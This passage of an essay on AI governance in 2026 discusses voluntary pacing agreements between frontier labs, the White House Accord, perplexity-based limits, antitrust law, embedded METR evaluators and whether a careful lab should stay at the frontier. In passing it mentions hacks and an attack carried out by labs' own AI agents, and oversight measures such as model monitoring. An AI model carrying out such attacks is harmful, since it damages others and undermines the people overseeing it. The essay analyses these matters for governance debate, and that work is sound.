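Some of the best-known advocates of regulation don't work at a frontier lab. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. He and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, supported SB 1047 more firmly than Anthropic did. Newsom still vetoed it. Other eminent researchers had opposed the bill, including Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, whom Newsom then asked to help advise the state.

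Hinton and Bengio have scientific standing and no product to sell, so nobody can plausibly accuse them of seeking rules that favour a company of their own. Bengio also leads the *International AI Safety Report*, which gives him access to governments even though he doesn't build frontier models. But neither of them can test a model that a lab is keeping private, and they depend on the labs for much of the newest evidence.

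Departing employees have seen some of that evidence themselves, and giving up a well-paid job makes their fears more believable. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, shortly before Amodei first called for the industry to slow down. Alberto thinks Coxon's resignation brought safety concerns into the mainstream, as he writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But Coxon resigned during a series of hacks by AI agents, so the effect of his resignation is hard to separate from the effect of the hacks, and Trump still rejected a slowdown.

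Employees who stay can also influence politics. After Bores lost, OpenAI's staff objected so strongly to Brockman's donations that he withdrew a planned $25 million gift to Leading the Future, equal to nearly half of what the group reported spending on the midterms.

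## Agreeing with rivals to slow down together

Labs could also slow down together without waiting for a law. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's argument that because legislation takes time and AI is advancing quickly, companies should work together voluntarily on standards in the meantime.

The replacement argument would not apply if rivals agreed to slow down too, because nobody would fill the gap. In the earlier example, a leader with a three-month lead delayed by six months but moved the date back by only three. If its nearest rival had also delayed by six months, and nobody else was close, the date would have moved back by six.

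An agreement between labs to slow down needs a measurable limit, a way to check that each lab keeps to it, and a response if one cheats. It must also cover enough labs and be legal. By the start of December 2026, no frontier labs had publicly reached such an agreement, though the heads of several had said they favoured slowing down.

### What makes cooperation more likely

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued that competition can lead AI companies to spend too little on safety, even if all of them would be better off spending more. They listed five conditions that make cooperation more likely: companies trust one another, gain a lot by cooperating, lose a lot if nobody cooperates, lose little by cooperating alone, and gain little by not cooperating when the others do.

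Grace's invented payoffs give a feel for how much these conditions matter. In her safety-or-suicide race, changing any one payoff by two units lowers how sure each player must be that the other will hold off:

| Change | Trust needed |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Both gain more if both hold off | 57% |
| A player loses less by holding off alone | 67% |
| A player does worse by building alone | 57% |
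| Both lose more if both build | 67% |

Outside inspectors could help in two of these ways, by exposing a lab that cheats before it gains much or does its rivals much harm. Together, those two changes lower the required trust to 40%. An accident can also help, by convincing labs that a race is more dangerous than they thought.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield recommended, among other things, that companies open more of their development to outside scrutiny. By the end of 2026, labs had acted on this recommendation more than on the others.

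### From the employees' letter to OpenAI's statement

In June, Anthropic offered to slow down, but only if other developers at or near the frontier also slowed "in a verifiable manner", as Lawfare quotes it. Tech Trenches says in *Same Song, New Ticker* that it dismissed the offer at the time as a pledge Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse.

In July, employees of several leading labs published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. *Pacing* means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. According to Samaa TV's *Sam Altman says AI progress may need to slow for public safety*, the employees urged the US government to support international work on ways to slow frontier AI when necessary. They didn't ask their own employers to slow down yet, so the headline of CBS News' *Workers at leading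 AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* makes the letter sound more drastic than it was.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Altman had criticised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause, but he now said that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare. He added that a slowdown shouldn't look like collusion between the leading labs.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. Amodei proposed three steps:

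1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself only to letting evaluators in. It made no promise to slow down alone.

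The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within 48 hours. Altman promised that OpenAI, too, would let evaluators in, but the article mentions no similar promise from Musk or Hassabis. President Trump soon called fears about AI a "hoax".

The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports a fuller answer that Altman gave a few days later. He accepted that pacing would make OpenAI move more slowly than it otherwise could, and thought it was worth it. OpenAI had begun writing safety cases, which are structured arguments that an activity is safe enough, before large reinforcement learning runs. He hoped other labs would develop their own.

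On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of the results. The companies will also meet to set common standards, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord sets up no common auditor or single testing method. Axios summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The Accord does not limit how fast the companies develop AI.

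Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the Accord "a significant positive step", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). These accounts do not name him among the early supporters of Amodei's essay. A lab can support the Accord without thinking that anyone should slow down, so his approval is weak evidence of whether Meta would join a slowdown.

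The first proposal for a specific kind of limit came from OpenAI. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on capability levels they wouldn't exceed until they could better understand and monitor their models. Altman backed him. Altman and Greg Brockman repeated the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, and also called for limits, which would change over time, on how much smarter than people AI becomes.

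The table separates what companies promised in these months from what they merely endorsed.

| Date in 2026 | Event | What companies promised to do |
|---|---|---|
| July | Employees' letter | Nothing |
| September | Amodei's essay and Altman's reply | Let in outside evaluators (Anthropic and OpenAI) |
| 29 September | White House Accord | Keep internal controls, with outside evaluation and a board committee (six companies) |
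| 22 November | Pachocki's proposal | Nothing |
| 30 November | Altman and Brockman's statement | Publish a measure of its progress (OpenAI) |

None of these promises limits how fast a company can develop AI. A company that broke one would risk embarrassment and perhaps trouble with investors, but the Accord itself isn't legally enforceable.

### Perplexity as a common limit

Pachocki wants to base the shared limits partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. A perplexity of 4 means that, on average, the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens.

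Perplexity has some advantages as the measure for an agreement. It is a single number that takes little compute to calculate, and it improves fairly smoothly as models grow, so labs would know when they were approaching a threshold. Altman and Brockman call it OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ" and have decided to publish OpenAI's progress on it despite the commercial sensitivity, which gives rivals a figure to compare with their own.

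But labs can't simply compare their published perplexity figures. Suppose one model splits a passage into 100 tokens and has a perplexity of 8, while another splits it into 150 tokens and has a perplexity of 4. The second looks better, but both give the whole passage the same probability, because 8 to the power of 100 equals 4 to the power of 150. Labs would have to correct for this and test their models on the same texts. Someone would also have to keep those texts secret, since a model that had seen them in training would score too well.

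Perplexity also doesn't measure some of what worries the labs. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A limit on perplexity would therefore mostly restrain pretraining, whereas OpenAI's summer pause applied to reinforcement learning. Altman and Brockman want to use perplexity alongside other evaluations, which could fix this, but they don't say which ones.

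The condition for passing a threshold is even less settled. Altman and Brockman think the first threshold should depend on *monitorability*, how well people can follow what a model is doing. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, Pachocki didn't specify the first limit or when it might take effect. A lab can therefore endorse the proposal without knowing whether it would ever have to stop.

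### Competition law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Rivals who agree to produce less or postpone a product are likely to draw suspicion, because they save money while their customers go without. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the carmakers settled. A joint promise by AI labs not to train a better model before a certain date could look similar.

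Safety may be a weak legal defence for an agreement between labs to slow down. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court held that companies can't defend an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. Labs that justify a joint slowdown by saying that racing makes AI dangerous would be making almost the same claim.

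The legal risk would depend heavily on the form of the agreement. A common safety test that any company can take resembles the standards that many industries already have, and courts usually weigh the benefits of such standards against their harm to competition. An agreement to halve the rate of progress directly restricts output. If a court found it illegal, customers could sue for three times their losses, and in serious cases the government can bring criminal charges.

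*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter labs from even modest cooperation, such as testing models together or sharing information, even when this clearly does good. Lawfare describes a coordinated pause as the most acute case of this problem, since the most valuable kind of cooperation may also be the riskiest legally.

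A lab doesn't need permission to slow down by itself, even in the hope that others will follow, and rivals don't need it to lobby together for a law that slows them all. Altman is therefore right that OpenAI doesn't have to wait for an antitrust exemption before it accepts auditors or writes safety cases. But the Federal Trade Commission has taken action against companies for publicly inviting rivals to collude, even when nobody accepted. A public offer to slow down if others do is fairly close to such an invitation, although its purpose is different.

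Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that Amodei wants the government to grant an antitrust exemption for the limits on progress in his second step. Informal approval wouldn't be enough. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected oil companies' defense that federal officials had known about their scheme and gone along with it. Trump's signature on the Accord probably gives labs little protection for the same reason.

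The Justice Department can also tell companies in writing that it doesn't intend to sue over a particular plan. This would give the labs some reassurance, but state governments and customers could still sue. Only Congress can create a full exemption, though it has already passed one law that might help. Under the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, the President can approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, which gives the companies a defence against antitrust suits. The government used this power during the COVID-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. But the law is meant to increase production, so using it to slow production down would be a stretch, and a president who calls the danger a hoax has no reason to try.

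### What embedded evaluators can see

If labs agree on a limit, someone has to check that they respect it. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees now had desks in its offices, company computers, and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff can share information with them as they would with a colleague.

Some things remain off limits to the evaluators, including customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture (internal design) of Anthropic's models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic is worried about leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will try to share details of the architecture when they really matter.

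METR can publish its conclusions about risks, incidents and company practices. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can redact information in narrow categories defined beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

Anthropic agreed to these terms after some resistance. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR had asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about the limits on its access. Other evaluators have weaker terms. For example, SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one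 chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish.

Mowshowitz calls the evaluator commitments from Anthropic and OpenAI excellent but thinks neither company has fully kept its promise to give evaluators employee-like access. He attributes this mostly to the labs' wish to protect their intellectual property. An ordinary employee can't see everything either, so how far the companies fall short depends on which employee is used for comparison. Anthropic is comparing METR's access with that of its own risk team, but it still withholds the architecture.

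That exclusion could matter for an agreement about pace. METR should be able to tell whether Anthropic has started a large training run, but it may find it harder to tell whether a new design makes that run far more productive than an earlier one with the same number of chips. If labs agreed to limit computing power, a better design would be an obvious way to get around the limit.

The size of the team is another problem. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Large banks, which Anthropic uses as a comparison, have whole teams of resident examiners, and Krell expects METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own evaluators, whereas a regulator chooses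 a bank's examiners.

Even so, six people could check a simple limit, because confirming that a company hasn't begun a training run takes much less work than judging whether its models are safe. The evaluators also wouldn't need to tell rivals how the company trains its models, only whether it had kept to the limit. METR's present arrangement doesn't provide for such reports, since the team at Anthropic works separately even from METR colleagues who deal with the company on other projects.

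Quick checks would also make cheating less rewarding. The simplest response to cheating is for the other labs to speed up again. If evaluators discover a secret training run after a month, the cheating lab has gained about a month, but if nobody notices for six months, an honest lab may have lost its place at the frontier. Neither the Accord nor OpenAI's statement sets out a response to cheating.

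### Labs outside an agreement

An agreement to slow down can delay a new capability by no more than its members' lead over the best lab outside it. The leading American companies are too close together for one of them to achieve much by slowing down alone. They could achieve more by slowing down together, because they could use their joint lead over Chinese labs, which Epoch put at seven months on average. Amodei hopes to gain "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. American labs can't get that much time unless Chinese labs slow down too or fall further behind.

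This explains why Amodei combines pacing with tighter controls on chip exports and better protection against theft of models. A commentary in The New Indian Express sees a tension between asking the United States to slow down and asking it to widen its lead. It describes a model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute. In one of the model's outcomes, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it. By this account, the laggard stops sprinting when it fears a catastrophe more, and cutting its supply of chips doesn't increase that fear. Export controls might still gain time by slowing the sprint, but they make it harder to persuade China that the slowdown is about safety. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to "curb China's AI development".

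Checking a deal with China would be much harder than checking one between companies in San Francisco. Amodei compares a possible speed limit on AI that improves itself to the SALT agreements on nuclear missiles. The New Indian Express objects that a satellite can count missiles, but a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering questions. It also mentions the 1963 test ban treaty, which covered nuclear tests in the atmosphere but left out underground tests because other countries couldn't reliably detect them. A first agreement with China might likewise have to cover only what each side can observe. In November, Amodei praised the White House for a smaller step, setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

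Some American companies are outside the Accord too. The heads of Microsoft and AMD and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting, but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that none of them signed. This matters less for now if their companies are too far behind to take the lead when the signatories slow down.

### Anthropic's example and the July attack

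Willingness to slow down spread through the industry mainly after the attack on Hugging Face. Altman called it the first security incident he had "felt very viscerally", and was already talking about pacing in July. OpenAI paused some of its training in August. According to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026), Bloomberg reported on 11 September, the day before Amodei's essay, that Altman had told his staff OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading labs. Altman later said pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks. OpenAI therefore can't have changed its attitude in response to Anthropic's promise to let in evaluators.

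Anthropic's offer in June came before the attack, but rivals don't seem to have matched it until their own agents had frightened them. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic had asked others in June to move first or at the same time, whereas in September it made an unconditional promise, which may be why Altman could match it so quickly.

His promise to let in evaluators is the best evidence that Anthropic's first step had an effect, because it came within days and copied a specific commitment. OpenAI had already favoured independent evaluation in July, so Amodei may have sped up and strengthened a plan that OpenAI would have adopted anyway. Anthropic, which signed the Accord, may also have influenced its requirement for outside evaluators, but by then the break-ins alone gave the White House a reason to want them.

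Anthropic probably had less influence on the proposal for shared limits. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had already suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit the growth of AI capabilities to a certain rate per year. OpenAI's chief scientist did not suggest how to measure such a limit until more than three years later, after an attack by the company's own agents.

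## What a careful lab near the frontier adds and costs

Until a law or agreement restrains its rivals, a careful lab has to assume that some of them will carry on even if it holds back. Many people at the frontier accept this and conclude that careful people should stay in front. Karnofsky (2022) described the problem behind this conclusion in *Racing through a minefield*. Developers who advance AI too fast could cause a catastrophe, but if they go too slowly, someone less cautious could cause it instead.

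Amodei says Anthropic's founders believed that a company which built AI carefully could make the overall risk lower than it would be without that company. Critics think another strong competitor raises the risk. Both sides are comparing the real world with one without Anthropic, which nobody can observe, so their conclusions depend heavily on what they assume would have happened there.

### The case for staying in front

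Anthropic argued in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that safety researchers need the most capable models. Some dangers may appear only in models close to human ability. Some safety methods don't work on small models, and others may stop working as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on large models can prove it. Anthropic added that using another company's model as a customer isn't enough, because researchers need to look inside a model and retrain it.

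The argument that researchers need to work at a frontier lab is weaker than it was in 2023, because anyone can now inspect and retrain open-weight models only a few months behind the best ones. A researcher who can wait that long can work elsewhere, as long as companies keep releasing such models. A frontier lab still has an advantage in studying how the newest models behave and in building what it learns into a product that people use.

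A lead also gives a lab time for caution. Karnofsky has argued that a lab several months ahead could use its own models to do safety research and produce convincing demonstrations of danger. According to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he now sees large amounts of concrete safety work that people could start at once. If a model one day learns to do most AI research by itself, the lab in front will be the first to choose whether to publish a warning, slow down or press on.

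Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, so he has an interest in this argument. But he called helping an AI lab the trickiest of the options he was considering and the one with the most potential for harm.

A careful lab can also attract staff who worry about what they are building. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character, after almost seven years at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) felt worse about an AI industry without Anthropic than one with it. He thinks frontier labs are unusually well placed to show others how to test for danger, share credible evidence of it and support regulation, and that Anthropic is unusually likely to do so. But he is less sure than he would like to be that the company does more good than harm. He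 also gives AI at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, and thinks Anthropic could play an important part in that.

### What critics think it costs

The most direct cost is speed. Amodei himself concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

Karnofsky thought a careful lab could keep this effect small by never releasing anything more advanced than its rivals had already released. Anthropic roughly met that condition with the first Claude. But *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes a near-consensus among insiders by early 2026 that Anthropic had pulled ahead in the areas that mattered. Its lead was especially strong in coding agents, which speed up AI research, so its rivals had a strong reason to build better ones.

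People who worry about AI have sped up its development before. Members of Anthropic's founding team led the training of GPT-3, a predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT. They did this at OpenAI, so it doesn't count against the decision to found Anthropic, and another team might have trained a similar model a little later.

A lab with a reputation for care may also make the race look respectable. Carlsmith worries that safety researchers who join an AI company appear to approve of its conduct more than they do, and that the public then trusts the company too much. Campaigners such as Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, want companies to stop building more capable AI. Lawmakers may find it harder to demand this while well-known safety researchers are helping to build such AI.

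In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, a collection of short posts on the discussion site LessWrong, Samin claims that dozens of Anthropic employees who work on making models more capable wouldn't do that work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The number is his own estimate, but if he is right about the pattern, Anthropic has added to the total effort that goes into capabilities, because rivals would never have had these people's work.

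Carlsmith sees a separate risk in gathering so many safety researchers in one company. They may come to think alike and hesitate to criticise their employer, and some would be more useful at nonprofits, in governments or at other labs.

Anthropic's staff sometimes criticise it in public. When Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, he wrote that people at Anthropic understand the dangers but are "locked in a race to get there first", on the theory that no rival will act as responsibly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two of the company's senior safety researchers then confirmed parts of his account. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks wrote that companies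 keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon says he never saw Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expects that a company under pressure to race will eventually have to. He also describes what sometimes felt like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which can help to justify pushing ahead. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he gave up money to say this. But he had worked there for only four months, and he still owns shares in OpenAI.

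### Whether a careful lab would ever stop

Many critics think a lab that stays in the race to act well later will always find a reason to delay acting well. Karnofsky admits that until AI becomes dangerous enough to threaten humanity, there is nearly always an argument for moving fast and raising money now to stay relevant and do good later. In the forum discussion *Anthropic announces new S.O.T.A. Claude 3*, one commenter argued that safety-conscious leaders almost always have to make the same decisions as everyone else to stay in charge.

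Anthropic's record partly supports the critics. In early 2023 it said it planned to commit to developing models beyond a certain level only if it could meet safety standards. It made that commitment later that year but dropped it in 2026, although employees had assured Oliver Habryka that it was binding. But Anthropic also held Mythos back and postponed a training run, which a lab that always made the same decisions as its rivals wouldn't have done. Still, it has yet to make a sacrifice that risks its place at the frontier.

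In remarks quoted in the comments on Carlsmith's essay, Karnofsky, speaking only for himself, said that if he ran such a company, he would stop if a model could cause unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If he couldn't tell whether it wanted to, he would ask what a pause could accomplish. It might persuade governments and other companies to act, or they might laugh at it and continue the race.

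This seems a reasonable way to decide, but it brings the replacement argument back just when a careful lab is supposed to matter most. The lab stays in front so that it can act well in an uncertain emergency, but when the emergency comes, it carries on because it expects its rivals to.

Money makes stopping even harder. Carlsmith points out that employees who own shares could lose a lot of money if their company dropped out of the race, and that its leaders have the most shares and the most influence over the decision. He has decided to accept shares for now, partly because he could give some of the money away, but says he may give up the shares later.

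Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. Mowshowitz replied that he saw no explanation of why Amodei expected the company to find this out and then stop.

### Putting numbers on the comparison

A simple formula separates the main disagreements. Let *p* be the amount by which staying at the frontier raises the careful lab's chance of leading when AI becomes dangerous. Let r_rival be the risk of catastrophe if a rival leads and r_careful the risk if the careful lab does (here *r* is a risk, not the replaced share). Finally, let *a* be the risk that the careful lab adds by accelerating the race. By staying, the lab reduces the total risk by

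*p* × (r_rival − r_careful) − *a*.

Suppose *p* is 0.3 and the two risks are 10% and 6%. The first part is then 0.3 × 4, or 1.2 percentage points. If acceleration adds more than 1.2 points of risk, the careful lab increases the total risk by staying. If the lab would otherwise have had no chance of leading, its presence lowers the total risk from 10% to 8.8% before counting acceleration. Acceleration would cancel that gain if it multiplied both risks by about 1.14.

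These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of the terms. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is his personal judgement, and it doesn't distinguish between leaders. Even the sign of *a* is somewhat uncertain, because the race models give different results on whether an extra competitor adds to the danger.

The formula also treats the rivals' risk as fixed, although a careful lab can raise or lower it. If Anthropic hires people who would have made OpenAI more careful, the gap between the two labs grows partly because OpenAI becomes less careful. Suppose rivals would have carried a risk of 9% with those people and carry 10% without them. The total risk with the careful lab is still 8.8%, but without that lab it would have been 9% rather than 10%, so the gain shrinks from 1.2 percentage points to 0.2.

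Rivals may instead become safer by copying the careful lab or obeying laws it helped to pass. If that lowers their risk from 10% to 9.5%, the total risk falls to 8.45% and the gain rises to 1.55 points.

The gap between the labs also depends on how hard it is to make AI safe. Anthropic described three possibilities in 2023, ranging from a world where existing methods are nearly enough to one where nobody can control a system much more capable than people. Again with invented risks and *p* = 0.3, the careful lab's lead is worth:

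| Making AI safe is | Risk if a rival leads | Risk if the careful lab leads | Gain before acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1% | 0.5% | 0.15 points |
| Hard but possible | 30% | 15% | 4.5 points |
| Practically impossible | 90% | 88% | 0.6 points |

Anthropic accepts that its choices matter much less if safety is easy. If safety is practically impossible, a careful leader would fail almost as surely as a reckless one, as the commenter on Claude 3 pointed out. Anthropic says its role would then be to provide evidence of this and warn the world's institutions, so that they could prevent anyone from building dangerous AI. The case for leading is therefore strongest when safety is hard but possible. But extra time for research would be especially valuable then, so speeding up AI development would probably also do more harm.

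### If every lab is replaceable

The argument for staying in front assumes that rivals make up for whatever a lab gives up. If so, they would presumably have done most of what Anthropic does if it had never existed, and its arrival should have changed as little as its departure would. Anthropic's defenders can't dismiss every harm because a rival would have caused it anyway and also give the company full credit for its safety research, since Hubinger and his colleagues would probably have done some of that research elsewhere.

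One consistent answer is that rivals would replace a lab's capabilities but not its care. Someone else would train a comparable model at about the same time, with weaker precautions. Then *a* is close to zero, and the careful lab still improves matters by leading. This resembles the argument that George should take the weapons job to keep out a more zealous chemist.

However, it fits badly with Amodei's concession. If a careful lab speeds up the field by being ahead, the field should slow down at least a little when that lab drops back, and Kaplan's remark that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training can't be quite right. Amodei can still argue that the extra time would be worth less than the influence Anthropic would lose. That claim is much more modest than saying restraint achieves nothing, and it needs evidence about both effects.

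Critics who think Anthropic greatly accelerated the race by joining it have reason to doubt that rivals would fully replace it if it left.

Joining the frontier and leaving it needn't have equal effects. Anthropic has trained thousands of people, shown customers what coding agents can do and ordered an enormous amount of computing power. If it closed, rivals could hire its staff, take over its chips and serve its customers. Founding Anthropic might have brought a dangerous capability forward by six months, while closing it now might delay that capability by only one. Closing the company could therefore be a mistake even if founding it was one too.

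A lab that pauses, unlike one that closes, can keep its staff and much of its computing power away from rivals. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race by itself and turn to advocacy or to safety research that it publishes. That would slow the field more than closing the company would.

### Whether second place would be enough

A lab could also stay close to the front without trying to lead. In a footnote, Amodei writes that the race to the top still works "to some extent" for a lab that is behind, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz takes this as another reason to doubt that racing for first place is worthwhile, particularly since he considers even Anthropic's precautions woefully inadequate.

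Anthropic's history supports the footnote. It published its safety framework in September 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was the strongest model available, and it had no strong claim to the lead until it released Claude 3 in March 2024. Other companies copied its most influential practice while it was behind. Anthropic did need its lead to be the first to warn governments about Mythos, though it was probably first by only a few months.

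The earlier numbers illustrate how much a lab would give up by settling for second. If it leads 30% of the time and lowers its rivals' risk from 10% to 9.5%, it reduces the total risk by 1.55 percentage points, before accounting for acceleration. If it never leads and, with slightly less influence, lowers their risk only to 9.6%, the reduction is 0.4 points, about a quarter as much. But if the careful lab isn't much safer than the others, and the risk when it leads is 9% instead of 6%, competing for first reduces the total risk by only 0.65 points, and settling for second still achieves about 60% of that.

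People who think the labs are about equally dangerous should therefore prefer Anthropic to come second. Those who think Anthropic is much safer than the others have more reason to want it to come first, unless the race for first place adds a lot of danger. In the first example, second place is better if taking it avoids more than 1.15 points of risk from acceleration.

A lab in second place can add to the pressure on the leader. Suppose a rival leads Anthropic by one month and everyone else by six. If the rival delays its next model by six months to make it safe, Anthropic can overtake the rival after one month. Anthropic could give the rival more time by promising not to overtake a leader that slows down for safety, similar to the promise in OpenAI's Charter to stop competing. Anthropic's conditional offer in June 2026 was much narrower.

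Holding second place on purpose may also be difficult. Coding agents earned Anthropic a lot of money while they were the best available, and the company now has enormous bills for computing power. A lab that aims for second could slip to fifth, where rivals have less reason to copy it and legislators less reason to consult it. Karnofsky's condition offers a compromise, in which the lab builds the best model it can but keeps it private until a rival releases something similar. The lab could then study the newest models and warn governments about them without raising the public standard that rivals have to beat. But it would lose revenue in the meantime, and rivals who heard about the private model might speed up anyway.

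### Whether structure mainly decides who leads

The replacement argument implies that a lab's charter and policies mainly affect who leads. But if it matters a great deal who leads, they also affect the danger by changing the leader. The world loses little when a careful lab falls behind if it hardly matters who leads. In the formula, the first part is zero when r_rival equals r_careful, however large *p* is. A lab can't consistently claim both that rules like its own make little difference to safety and that it would be a disaster if a rival without them took the lead.

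There is also little sign that corporate structure has so far decided which labs lead. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, yet they have fared differently. Google, whose parent is an ordinary company, has also been at or near the top. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* links Anthropic's rise to its coding agents and the quality of its models, while OpenAI seemed to stumble. A much stricter structure might well make a lab lose its position, but no frontier lab has tried one for long enough to show whether it would.

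Structure probably matters more for r_careful, the risk when the careful lab leads. The 6% in the example assumes that the lab would behave better than its rivals in an emergency. But on Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's founders and employees can overrule its Long-Term Benefit Trust. They would also lose the most money if the company stopped. The 6% would be easier to believe if trustees without a financial stake could order a halt on their own.
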